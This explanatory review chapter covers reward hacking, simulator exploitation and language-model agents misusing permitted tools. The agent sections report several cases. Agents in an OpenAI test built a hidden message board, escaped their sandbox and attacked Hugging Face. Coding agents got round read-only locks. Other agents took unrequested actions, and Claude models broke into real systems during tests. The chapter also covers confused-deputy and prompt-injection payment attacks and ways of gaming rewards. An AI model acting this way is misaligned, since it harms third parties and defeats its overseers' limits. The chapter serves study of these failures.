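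*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) found a sharper contrast in policies trained entirely on the predictions of a neural network that models a four-legged robot's movements. Singh tested the policies in a separate physics simulator, not on a real robot. A policy trained in the published network had a predicted return of 2.07 and fell in 10 per cent of test episodes. Policies trained in three networks that Singh rebuilt had higher predicted returns, of 5.13, 3.95 and 3.79, but fell in every episode. These failed policies also took the network 6.6 to 7.9 times further from its training data than a policy that could already walk, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the published network.

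Ordinary transfer loss would explain why performance fell, but not why it fell most for the policies with the highest predicted returns. A designer can look for the same pattern over time by saving a policy at several points in training and testing each version outside the simulator. If real performance falls while the simulated score keeps rising, the policy is probably exploiting an error in the simulator.

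### How large should a safety margin be?

The simplest remedy is to leave a safety margin. If the designer of the braking car plans for a friction of 0.65, the car must start braking 31.4 metres from the line. This adds about 0.27 seconds per stop compared with the 26-metre policy. When the real friction is 0.7, the car stops 2.2 metres before the line. A 40-metre rule would work on much slipperier roads, but would add 0.7 seconds per stop even when the road is dry.

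It is hard to know what to plan for. Suppose the designer simulates a thousand stops with friction varying between 0.78 and 0.82. The longest takes 26.1 metres, so the designer adds a metre for safety and requires 27.1. The real car still overruns by 2 metres. Simulating more stops would not have helped, because they would all have used the same wrong range.

A margin sized for one error may also be too small when two occur together. If the real brakes respond 0.2 seconds late, the car travels another 4 metres before it begins to slow. The 31.4-metre rule, which was enough for a friction of 0.7, is then 1.8 metres too short.

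The agent can also move to conditions for which the margin is too small. At 20 metres per second, the friction error adds 3.6 metres to the stopping distance, so a fixed margin of 5 metres is enough. At 30 metres per second, the same error adds 8.2 metres, and the car overruns the margin by 3.2 metres. If the agent controls its speed and gets more reward for going faster, it has a reason to drive at speeds where the margin fails.

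### Randomised physics and penalties for uncertainty

Domain randomisation trains a policy in many versions of the simulator, with different values for properties such as friction, mass and delay, so that the policy cannot rely on any one version. If friction varies from 0.6 to 0.9 and the car must stop in time in every version, it has to leave 34 metres for braking.

Training usually maximises an average over the versions, though, which is weaker than requiring the policy to meet the limit in every version. *SPiDR* (Qu et al., 2025) shows that the average cost in simulation can underestimate the cost in reality. Suppose friction is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 with equal probability, and the car may overrun by no more than 1.1 metres on average. The 26-metre policy overruns by 3.1 metres in the first version and not at all in the others, an average of just over 1 metre. The policy therefore meets the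 limit, but on a real road with a friction of 0.7 it overruns by 3.1 metres every time.

A policy can also overfit to the particular simulator versions it trained on. Muratore and colleagues estimate how much better another policy could do on a sample of simulators, and stop training when the difference is small. The policies they trained this way ran on two real balancing machines without further training. The estimate helps only if the real system resembles the sampled simulators, because it cannot show that the whole range of friction values is wrong.

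As and colleagues add a penalty wherever the simulator versions predict different outcomes. In the braking example, versions with different friction predict similar outcomes for gentle braking but different ones for braking at the limit, so the penalty discourages only the risky behaviour. On two real robots, policies trained this way stayed within their safety limits and performed at least as well as those trained with ordinary domain randomisation. However, the penalty may also lead an agent to avoid high-reward situations that are safe in reality but uncertain in simulation.

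The safety proof requires the penalty to be large enough to cover the worst mismatch between the simulators and reality. Measuring that mismatch requires real data, so the method estimates it from how much the simulators differ from each other. This estimate fails if all the simulators share the same error. For example, if their friction values range only from 0.8 to 0.9, the car can stop within 26 metres in every simulator and the penalty is zero, even though the car can't stop in that distance on a real road with a friction of 0.7.

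Learned simulators can use a similar penalty, based on disagreement among several neural networks or among several outputs of a single network. Singh found that this disagreement ranked the errors of the four-legged robot's simulator well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 over 100 steps, but greatly understated their size. Only 4.6 per cent of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation, when about 68 per cent should have. Disagreement can therefore indicate which predictions to distrust but still give far too small a margin.

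The penalty didn't reliably produce walking either. When Singh rebuilt the simulator with five outputs and trained two policies with the penalty, one stood still and the other fell in every test episode. In another simulator, the penalty outweighed any reward for walking, so the policy learned to end each predicted episode immediately. Singh traced some of that simulator's problems to mistakes in how it was trained, so the result is weak evidence against such penalties in general.

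### Measuring near the limit

Data from the real system can correct a simulator only if they include the relevant conditions. If a car always brakes gently from 40 metres, we can infer that friction is at least 0.51, but not whether it is 0.7 or 0.8, however many times the car stops. Distinguishing those values requires braking hard, preferably on an empty road.

The recordings used for Singh's rebuilt simulators had the same weakness. They contained 10,000 steps of walking and no falls. When Singh ran the failed policies inside those simulators, at most 0.2 per cent of the predicted episodes ended in a fall, but the policies fell in all 80 physics tests.

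A simulator that is more accurate on ordinary movements may not produce better policies. Singh adjusted copies of the published network to match the test physics more closely. All 18 copies tested predicted the robot's next state better than the original, but 13 produced policies that failed. Singh could better predict which simulators would produce good policies by running an existing walking policy in each one, although a team building its first robot may not have such a policy. Bronars and colleagues saw a related effect on a real robot arm. After they fitted the simulator to each controller setting, the stiff, heavily damped settings had the smallest modelling errors, but policies trained with those settings deviated most from the simulation on the arm. Varying the simulator's parameters by 10 per cent did not remove the resulting oscillation.

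One response is to look for the errors that a learner would find. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, train a simulator against an opponent that searches for the policies whose value the simulator misjudges most. They then collect data where the opponent finds large errors. In their experiments, this reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered for good policies by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2. Near a safety limit, however, collecting those data may mean taking the risk that using a simulator was supposed to avoid.

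The opposite approach is to keep the policy within conditions that researchers have already measured. Maloney, Ramchandani and colleagues (2026), in *All You Need Is Low Fidelity*, did this for a soft robotic fish. Their simulator calculates thrust from the tail's speed at each instant, so a small, fast flutter produces as much thrust as a large, slow stroke. A policy that controlled the motor directly learned to flutter. Only 44 per cent of the power in its tail movement was below 4 beats per second, the highest frequency they had used to fit the fluid model.

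Limiting the motor's speed did not keep the policy within the measured frequency range, because it made smaller movements at a higher frequency. Smoothing the policy's commands kept 93 per cent of the power in that range when the fish swam forwards, but only 68 per cent when the stroke reversed. Maloney and colleagues therefore let the policy choose only the shape and frequency of a rhythmic stroke, and capped the frequency. This put 97 per cent of the power in the measured range in simulation.

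With no further training, the restricted policy steered the real fish to within 20 centimetres of its target in 13 of 22 undisturbed runs and 7 of 8 disturbed ones, even though the simulated motor was far stronger and more responsive than the real one. The ceiling worked better than the speed limit because it restricted frequency, whose effects the fluid model could not capture. But Maloney and colleagues never ran the unrestricted policy on the real fish, so they do not know whether the flutter would have failed in water.

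## How do language-model agents put permitted tools to unintended uses?

The robotic fish had a single motor, so a cap on one frequency limited most of what it could do. A language-model agent acts through software tools that can do many things, so it can use only permitted tools and still cause a result that the list of permitted tools was supposed to prevent.

### How an agent acts, and who decides what it may do

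A language model only produces text, so developers turn it into an agent by connecting it to a program that runs commands. The model writes a tool call, which names a tool and supplies values such as a file name or an amount of money. The program executes the call and adds the result to the text the model reads next. This cycle repeats until the task ends.

Typical tools include a browser, tools for reading and writing files, and a package installer, which downloads ready-made software. Many agents also have a shell, which accepts any command a person could type.

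Several layers of control limit what an agent can do with its tools. The operating system determines which files it can change, and the sandbox determines which other computers it can reach. The program that runs the tools may also check each call. *CAGE* (2026) describes how the coding agent Claude Code does this in its "auto mode". Claude Code allows reading automatically and may allow edits inside the project without a check. It sends shell commands and actions that affect other systems to a classifier, which labels them safe, unsafe or in need of a person's approval.

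Giving an agent a tool is different from approving a particular use of it. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, examined three toolkits for building agents: LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. All three let developers choose which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. In a demonstration with a mock payment system, LangChain's standard path executed a correctly formatted call that redirected a merchant's income to an attacker's account, using a tool the agent was allowed to use.

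Mellafe Zuvic then added a checker that compares each value with a list the operator wrote and the model cannot change. The checker blocked the same call and all 48 prepared attempts to bypass it. An earlier version had allowed a payment whose amount was the special value "not a number", because it rejected amounts above a ceiling and a computer does not treat "not a number" as greater than anything.

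### Permission for an action and permission for an effect

Designers usually care about effects, such as whether a report survives, but most permissions apply to actions. An agent that may edit files but not delete them can still destroy a report by replacing all its text with a blank line. This obeys the rule because the file still exists.

Banning actions prevents an effect only if the designer finds every route to it, because an agent that tries every route may find one left open. On the nine-cell grid, the shield could find every route because its model listed every cell and every move. Nobody has a comparable model of everything an agent could do with a shell. Even a carefully designed check can miss a route. *CAGE* cites a stress test of Claude Code's auto mode in which an agent could make the same change through a tool that the classifier did not examine.

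Harmless actions can also combine into a harmful one. *ChainCaps* (2026) gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read salary data for internal use and to send messages. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let the agent send the salaries to someone outside the company. *ChainCaps* calls this "permission laundering" and proposes tracking data as it moves between tools, so that restrictions on the data still apply after the agent copies it.

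In *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026), an agent built on an openly available model broke an overall consent policy in 22 of 60 runs through steps that were each permitted. A guard that checked only intent made no measurable difference, while one that checked how the steps combined eliminated the failures.

Some violations don't show up in any single run. Suppose an agent may report the total pay of any group of at least nine people. One day it reports the total for a team of ten, and the next day the total for the same team without its manager. Both reports are allowed, but subtracting the second from the first gives the manager's pay. A guard can detect the problem only if it keeps a record of the first report and checks the second against it.

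*DelegateGuard* (2026) proves that a monitor that ignores both the content and the quantity of data cannot prevent leaks through a channel that the agent may use and outsiders can observe. Such a monitor cannot distinguish a harmless message from one containing a secret, so it must allow both or block both. Permissions can still stop the agent from using other channels, but preventing leaks through this one requires checking the content.

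### The confused deputy

In 1988, the programmer Norm Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a protected directory so that it could record its own use. The same directory held the billing records. A user who had no right to change those records told the compiler to save some output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records using its own permission.

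Hardy called this the confused deputy problem. A deputy is a program with legitimate authority, and it is confused when somebody gets it to use that authority for a purpose its owner did not intend. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a precise condition for agents. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of user and resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it opens a resource s for a user although

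(user, s) ∉ R but (agent, s) ∈ R.

For example, an employee who isn't allowed to open the personnel database asks an agent for everyone's salary. The agent has access to the database for administrative work, so it answers. It should have used the employee's permissions instead of its own.

A stranger can also cause an unintended use of a tool by hiding a request in something the agent reads. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One email contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes this request to a second agent that handles finance, without mentioning that the original task was only to read. The payment service pays because it receives valid credentials and has no way to detect that the request came from an email.

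Models vary widely in how often they follow planted instructions. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test of 27 models in which the instructions looked like part of the user's task. The 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action in 60 per cent of trials on average, and the 15 flagship models in 19 per cent. GPT-4o-mini attempted it in every trial, and a preview version of Gemini 3.1 Pro never did.

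In these cases, an outsider supplies the improper purpose. But an agent can also misuse its authority on its own, for example when it cannot finish its task as intended.

### A package service that became a message board

The largest known case involved agents that OpenAI was training and testing between May and July 2026. Many worked in sandboxes without internet access but still needed to install software, so OpenAI hosted a commercial package service called Artifactory that fetched packages from the internet for them. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most of the agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another.

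On 12 May, an agent needed a file it could not reach, so it left a note on the package service asking other agents to upload it. Other agents soon found such notes and added their own. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI explains that the agents used the shared credentials it had given them for installing packages and did not need a security flaw. Because they could store files where other agents could read them, they could communicate, although nobody had meant to allow it.

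By 26 May, some of the agents were going well beyond their permissions by exploiting a flaw in the service to reach the internet. The service had internet access for fetching packages, and it became a confused deputy when it used that access to carry out other requests from agents that had no access themselves.

OpenAI took the service offline on 5 July, after heavy use by the agents caused an outage. Rebuilding it erased the notes, and testing resumed on 7 July. By 8 July, agents had found another way to leave messages, which again required only the permissions for installing packages.

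*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. They were a small share of the tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Around 95 per cent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

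The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, in which a model must break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data as proof. Some of the tasks are impossible because the weakness does not give access to the data. METR reports that the test's developers did not intend this and estimate that it affects 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. According to OpenAI's records, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. Those 198 made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that worked on a task for longer were also more likely to join the board.

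The attack could not have improved the agents' scores. Most had already worked out the correct answers by a forbidden shortcut, but after reading about the test online, they reasoned that the scoring program would also check their method. Many joined the attack to look for information about that program. OpenAI's version of the program did not check the method.

Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran commands on 41 of the machines that Hugging Face used to process datasets, and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July and disclosed its involvement two days later. It paused some of its AI training for two weeks (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold in late August.

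### When a needed file is read-only

CircumEval, a set of tests from 2026, measures how coding agents respond when a file they need to edit is read-only. The agents are told to fix a bug in FastAPI, a widely used software framework. In five "source-locked" tasks, the agent cannot edit the file that contains the bug. In three "test-locked" tasks, it can fix the bug, but the test that the user wants to pass checks for the faulty behaviour and cannot be changed. No legitimate solution passes either kind of task, so the researchers counted every pass as a circumvention. They tested three models from early 2026, running Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in Claude Code and GPT-5.4 in OpenAI's Codex.

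The table shows how often the agents got round the lock.

| Model | Test-locked, ordinary request | Source-locked, ordinary request | Source-locked, told not to edit read-only files | Either type, told to stop and report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66% | 89% | 100% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94% | 99% | 46% | 0% |

The operating system refused every attempt to change the locked file, so the guarantee held, but the agents made the test pass by other means. Most solutions repaired the bug correctly, while a smaller number only changed what counted as passing. Whether a correct repair does any harm depends on why somebody locked the file. The lock succeeded if it was meant only to keep that file intact, but failed if it was meant to prevent any change in the program's behavior before review.

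Telling the agents not to edit read-only files did not help with the two Claude models on source-locked tasks. Transcripts show that the models often took this as a ban on editing the file but not on getting the same result another way. Telling them to stop and report if the bug was in a read-only file worked in all 240 runs, ten for each model on each task.

Other changes in wording had effects that are harder to explain. When the user pasted in the error message with a brief request to fix it, GPT-5.4's rate of getting round the lock on source-locked tasks fell from 99 to 10 per cent, but the Claude models' rates hardly changed. On four similar tasks built from another program, GPT-5.4 got round the lock in 19 of 20 runs on one task and never on the other three, while the Claude models did so in at least 16 of 20 runs on each.

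### Doing more than the user asked

Agents also exceed their authority when nothing blocks the task. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) studies harmless requests that an agent could complete within its scope, and counts an agent as overeager if it also takes steps that the user never approved. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) summarises about 7,500 runs over 500 scenarios, in which Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI took unrequested actions far more often than OpenHands, which asks before continuing.

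The wording of the request mattered here too. Claude Code was overeager in 17.1 per cent of cases when the request did not state what it was authorised to do, and in 0.0 per cent when the request did. The agent may therefore have been relying on that statement rather than working out the limits from the task itself.

*SNARE* (2026) ran 10,000 tests on four coding agents, each with five models, and found overeager behaviour in 19.5 per cent of the tests. In one task, agents moving data between systems exposed the passwords of a live service, although the task did not require it. The researchers designed and selected the scenarios to bring out such behaviour, so the rate in everyday use may be much lower.

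### Language models in gridworlds

In real software, it is often unclear what the designer wanted. In small artificial worlds, the researcher can define both the proxy reward (here the visible score) and the true reward (the hidden score). In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the AI Safety Gridworlds, nine such worlds from 2017, into text for language models. They told the models what they could do, but not the goal, the rewards or what counted as safe. They tested four models from 2025, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3-235B, for 100 episodes of up to 50 steps in each world.

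In one world, a short route to the goal crosses a square that the agent should avoid. Crossing it always lowers the hidden score, but lowers the visible score only if a supervisor is present. GPT-5-mini averaged 28.1 on the visible score and 13.4 on the hidden one. All four models preferred the short route whether or not the supervisor was there, so this gap is not good evidence that GPT-5-mini cheats when nobody is watching. The models may not have known that the square was forbidden.

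Another world, a boat race, rewards the agent for crossing arrows in the right direction, but its designer wants it to complete laps. GPT-5-mini ended up stepping back and forth over one arrow. This loop resembles a classic exploit, but it was a poor strategy even for collecting reward. GPT-5-mini averaged only 9.4 on the visible score, while the version of Qwen3 that reasons at length before acting completed laps and averaged 24.1. Telling the other version of Qwen3 to complete laps raised its hidden score from −9.1 to 22.0, but the reasoning version scored 48.4 without being told the goal.

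Behaviour that looks good can also be accidental. In an environment that tests whether an agent avoids being switched off, the reasoning version of Qwen3 scored well because it mistook the off switch for an object to collect.

Training on the visible score produced clearer evidence of gaming. Çağatan and Zhao trained four smaller models from the 2024 Qwen2.5 family. Before training, the models scored badly on both the visible and hidden measures, without a gap as large as the one that followed. After training, the two largest models scored about 22 on the visible measure in the boat race by stepping back and forth, but about 0 on the hidden one. The reasoning version of Qwen3 had earned a similar visible score by completing laps. In the supervisor world, the largest model reached about 40 on the visible measure and 25 on the hidden one, although the researchers stopped that run while it was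 still improving.

Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to a lack of exploration. The models understood the grid well enough to find a rewarding strategy immediately, so they never tried the intended one. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed this result but did not prevent it. Neither a longer record of past moves nor a training method that credited individual steps helped.

### Gaming the restriction or following the request?

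A coding agent that gets around a file lock may be gaming the restriction by looking for whatever the rule leaves open, because success earns reward. Or it may be doing what the user asked, because nobody told it the lock was meant to stop it. A read-only file is ambiguous, since somebody may have locked it by accident. If the only problem is that nobody stated the limit, stating it clearly should end the behaviour.

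Telling an agent what it is authorised to do sometimes largely prevents unintended use, as the statement of scope did with Claude Code. Anthropic found a similar effect when it reviewed four incidents, most of them in 2026, in which its Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it open. None of the prompts specified which systems the models were allowed to attack. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it had the same name as the fictional target. When Anthropic reran parts of the test with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

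The OpenAI incident does not fit this explanation. METR reports that the instructions limited agents to one specified weakness and warned that any other approach would count as a failure. Many agents also wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One wrote: "external infrastructure exploit is outside intended scope. However task impossible, peers doing it." A few refused to take part for that reason, so the limit was clear enough to act on.

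In another of Anthropic's incidents, Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic edited the record to make a simulation less plausible, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence against a simulation was unmistakable. In a simulated version of the incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1.

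OpenAI also found direct evidence that training had rewarded such behaviour. In one task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no option to set the time. The agent discovered that its browser had full control of the computer, used this to change the time, and received a reward. Attempts to probe the surrounding systems became more common during a training run that contributed to the research model. Like the gridworld experiments, this suggests that agents can learn from reward to look for unintended methods, even if they did not do so at first.

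CircumEval's result can support either explanation, because the instruction to stop and report shows the agent that the lock matters and also gives it an acceptable way to finish without passing the test. The weaker instruction, not to edit read-only files, set a limit but offered no such way to finish, and the Claude models still got round the lock on every source-locked run. This suggests that a permitted way to stop matters at least as much as knowing the limit. ExploitGym's agents had no obvious permitted way to stop when their task was impossible.

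OpenAI reports that its models' tendency to attack outside systems can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the instructions and software used in its products. Some of the instructions are to stay within bounds, but the software changed too, so the comparison does not show how much the instructions contributed. OpenAI is also expanding the part of its training that rewards models for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. This training has to distinguish impossible tasks from hard ones, or agents could earn the reward by giving up early. The distinction can be hard to make. ExploitGym, for example, includes 198 tasks that no model had solved, but that does not establish how many of them are impossible.

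## Can a small enough set of permitted policies make a flawed reward safe?

Rewarding an agent for stopping when its task is impossible repairs one flaw in the reward. A designer who cannot find every flaw might instead permit only policies on which the flaws do no harm. Whether this can work depends mainly on whether the agent may randomise. Most of the known theorems address only whether the flawed reward ranks any two policies in the wrong order, and a designer needs to know more than that.

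### When a score puts two policies in the wrong order

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare policies in pairs. Write J(π) for the true reward that policy π earns on average and P(π) for its proxy reward. The proxy is hackable on a set of permitted policies if the set contains two policies, π and π′, such that

P(π′) > P(π) but J(π′) < J(π).

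Moving from π to π′ then raises the score and makes the outcome worse. If the set contains no such pair, the proxy is unhackable on it. A proxy can still be unhackable if it gives equal scores to two policies when one is really better. A constant score is therefore always unhackable, and Skalse and colleagues call it trivial. A proxy that ranks the policies in the same order as the true reward is also unhackable, and they call it equivalent. They asked whether any other unhackable proxies exist.

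"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the true reward is one point per room but the proxy rewards only the attic. Cleaning just the attic scores 1 on both. Cleaning just the other two rooms scores 0 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because the kitchen is worth no more than either of them.

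Whether a proxy can safely ignore differences in value also depends on how large they are. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2 points, a proxy that pays one point for each is unhackable. It becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, because the kitchen alone is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

Now go back to one true point per room and the proxy that pays only for the attic, and permit just four policies.

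| Permitted policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Clean the attic | 1 | 1 |
| Clean the attic and bedroom | 1 | 2 |
| Clean all three rooms | 1 | 3 |

No policy in this restricted set scores higher than another on the proxy while scoring lower on the true reward. The restriction makes a hackable proxy unhackable by removing every policy that cleans another room but skips the attic.

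The problem returns if the robot may randomise among the four policies. Suppose it cleans all three rooms with probability 0.9 and otherwise cleans nothing. It then averages 0.9 on the proxy and 2.7 on the true reward, while always cleaning only the attic scores 1 on both. The attic policy scores higher on the proxy but cleans 1.7 fewer rooms on average. The proxy misranks the two policies in the same way for any probability between one third and one.

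Some mixtures are harmless. If the robot may either clean nothing or randomise between "attic" and "all three", every mixture of those two scores exactly 1 on the proxy, and the proxy stays unhackable.

### Why randomising makes the condition so strict

The reason lies in how reward adds up. A policy's discounted visit count for an action in a given state is the expected number of times it takes that action there, with later times counting for less:

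F(s, a) = Σₜ γᵗ × (probability of being in state s and taking action a at step t).

The policy's expected total reward is the sum of R(s, a) × F(s, a) over all states and actions, so it is linear in the visit counts F(s, a).

A robot in a single-state environment sweeps, mops or idles at each step. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, its discounted visit counts add up to 10. The true reward is 3 for sweeping, 2 for mopping and 0 for idling, while the proxy reward is 3, 1 and 0, respectively.

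| Chance of sweeping, mopping, idling | Visit counts | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 5, 3, 2 | 18 | 21 |
| 51%, 28%, 21% | 5.1, 2.8, 2.1 | 18.1 | 20.9 |

The second policy scores higher on the proxy reward but lower on the true reward, so the proxy is hackable. Yet both rewards rank the three jobs in the same order, and the best policy under both is to sweep all the time.

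If each policy is a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, all the policies with a given true reward lie on a flat surface, and so do all the policies with a given proxy reward. Where a true-reward surface crosses a proxy-reward surface, moving from the crossing point into a wedge between them raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward. The wedge starts at the crossing point, so even a tiny region around that point contains two policies where the one with the higher proxy reward has the lower true reward. This can be avoided only if the surfaces coincide, and because they are flat, the two rewards then have the same surfaces everywhere.

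Skalse and colleagues prove in their Theorem 1 that if a policy set contains an open set, any two non-trivial rewards that are unhackable on it are equivalent. A policy set contains an open set if it includes some policy and every policy whose action probabilities are close to that policy's in every state.

The set of all policies contains an open set, and Skalse and colleagues prove that two much smaller sets do too. The first contains only policies that earn nearly the maximum reward, which a designer might choose in the hope of ignoring bad policies that a good learner would never settle on. The second contains only policies that take one action at least 99 per cent of the time in each state. Because both sets contain open sets, neither restriction permits an unhackable proxy unless it is trivial or equivalent to the true reward.

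A proxy can differ from the true reward and still be equivalent to it. Osei added a bonus to help the cleaning robot on the five-by-five grid find its way. The bonus was γφ(s′) − φ(s), where s and s′ are the states before and after a move and φ is minus the distance still to go. Over an endless run, the discounted bonuses cancel except for −φ at the starting state. That amount is the same for every policy, so the bonus changes how fast an agent learns without changing how the policies rank.

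### What a finite list of policies allows

The result is more encouraging if the agent must choose from a finite list of policies and cannot randomise. Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues states that, for any true reward, such a list has an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to that reward. The theorem's original version required only that at least two policies on the list have different visit counts.

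The proof gradually changes the true reward into its opposite, which reverses the order of the policies. Before any pair changes places, two policies that had different scores become tied. The reward at the first such tie is unhackable, but the tie means it is not equivalent to the true reward.

Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, found a gap in this argument. The first tie may include all the policies at once, which leaves a constant reward. This always happens when the visit counts lie on a single line. Suppose the floor robot may only mop all the time, idle all the time, or do each half the time. Under any reward, mopping scores higher than idling, lower, or the same, so the three policies are ranked in one order, ranked in the reverse order, or all tied. The corrected theorem requires visit counts that do not all lie on one line.

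Bhamidipaty and colleagues consider the oversight minor. The excluded case, in which the policies lie on a line, helps the designer because a proxy that gets one comparison right gets them all right. If the house-cleaning robot may clean all three rooms or none, with any probability, then a proxy that rewards only cleaning the attic ranks every policy correctly. But the designer has already made most of the decisions by limiting the robot to those two outcomes.

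Theorem 2 also does not guarantee that a designer's own proxy is unhackable. The attic proxy is hackable on a finite list of only eight policies, one for each choice of which of the three rooms to clean. Finite lists can be very long. On the nine-cell grid, choosing one of four moves in each cell gives 4⁹, or 262,144, deterministic policies.

Even a short list of permitted policies may leave little room to simplify the reward. Skalse and colleagues examined a world with two states and two actions, which has four deterministic policies. Rewards could produce only 12 of the 24 possible rankings without ties. A non-trivial proxy could tie certain pairs of policies, but tying three made the reward constant.

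### The same question for simulators

A wrong simulator can also put policies in the wrong order, even when the reward is right. Bhamidipaty and colleagues call a simulator exploitable on a set of policies if one policy earns more than another in the simulator but less in reality. For example, a car that starts braking 26 metres from the line beats one that starts at 40 metres in simulation, but crosses the line on the real road, which is more slippery. If the car may only start braking between 40 and 50 metres from the line, the simulator's incorrect friction doesn't change the order, because later braking earns more both in simulation and on the road.

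A counterpart to Theorem 1 holds for simulators. On any policy set that contains an open set, every simulator is exploitable unless it ranks the policies in their true order or gives them all the same value. The proof of Theorem 1 does not carry over, because errors in the simulator's transitions between states compound over time, so the total reward is not linear in those errors.

The proof instead treats the expected reward as a function of the policy's action probabilities. At each policy, it compares the small change that would raise the simulated reward fastest with the one that would raise the real reward fastest. If the directions of these changes differ at some policy in the open set, some small change raises one reward and lowers the other. If they match throughout the open set, the algebraic form of these functions implies that the simulated and real rewards rank all policies in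 the same order. The same argument works for two reward functions, so it gives Theorem 1 as a special case.

Theorem 2 has no such counterpart. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give an example with two states, each with one rewarded action and one unrewarded action. The permitted policies choose the rewarded action in both states, in only one, or in neither. However the states lead to one another, the first policy gets the most reward and the last gets none. Every simulator therefore gives the same order, which means that no simulator in this example is exploitable, but also that none can differ from reality in its ordering. The example rules out a general guarantee that finite lists allow useful simplifications, but a particular simulator may still be safe on a particular list.

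Because small errors in the order may not matter, Bhamidipaty and colleagues also calculate how far ahead an agent can plan before large ones become possible. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step. Let δ be the largest error, for any state and action, in the probability that the simulator gives to any set of next states. Let ε be the tolerance. The simulator is ε-exploitable if it puts two policies in the wrong order and the gap between them is larger than ε both in the simulator and in reality. This cannot happen if the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is no longer than

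H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

With δ = 0.01 and ε = 1, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps, which means a discount factor of at most about 0.909. Extending the horizon to 101 steps with the same tolerance would require the simulator's largest error to be a hundred times smaller. If the designer keeps δ at 0.01 but uses γ = 0.99, an effective horizon of 100 steps, the theorem rules out wrong orderings only when the gap is above about 50 points, half the maximum possible reward.

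A simple case reaches this limit. An agent earns 1 point per step until it falls into a state that gives no reward and has no exit. In the simulator, going left is safe and going right has a 1 per cent chance of causing a fall. In reality, the risks are reversed. With an effective horizon of 11 steps, always going left is worth 11 points in the simulator and 10 in reality, while always going right is worth 10 in the simulator and 11 in reality. The gap between the two policies is exactly 1 point in both settings.

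In most cases the formula is far too cautious. Bhamidipaty and colleagues tried it on three-state examples with a maximum reward of 10. In two exploitable pairs, the actual gaps were 0.66 and 4.35, while the formula allowed for 8.79 and 8.52. It allowed for a gap of 5.58 even in a pair that ranked all the tested policies in the same order.

The formula is also difficult to apply to physical machines, because it measures whether the simulator predicts the right next state but not how close a wrong prediction is. Suppose a simulator divides a road into one-centimetre cells and always places the car one cell too far forward. Then δ is 1, the worst possible value, and H falls to 1 + ε steps. A short horizon also gives later events little weight. At γ = 0.909, an event 50 steps away has less than 1 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. The simulator and reality may then agree about two policies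 partly because a later crash has little effect on either total.

### From a bad pair to a bad outcome

The existence of a bad pair does not mean that training will find it. The floor robot's proxy is hackable, but a learner that maximises it will sweep all the time, which is also the best policy under the true reward. An unhackable proxy can still lead to a worse outcome. The attic proxy is unhackable on the four permitted policies, but a learner that maximises it may clean only the attic, since the other two rooms earn nothing, and so achieve a third of the best possible true reward.

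Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts pairs in which one policy has a low proxy score but happens to do enormous good. They point out that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change, so it hardly matters if its proxy undervalues doing so. Overvaluing is more dangerous, because training pushes the policy toward whatever the proxy overvalues. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses this asymmetry in a method that corrects a proxy from people's preferences between pairs of runs. When the proxy ranks a pair wrongly, the method tends to lower the score of the worse run instead of raising that of the better one.

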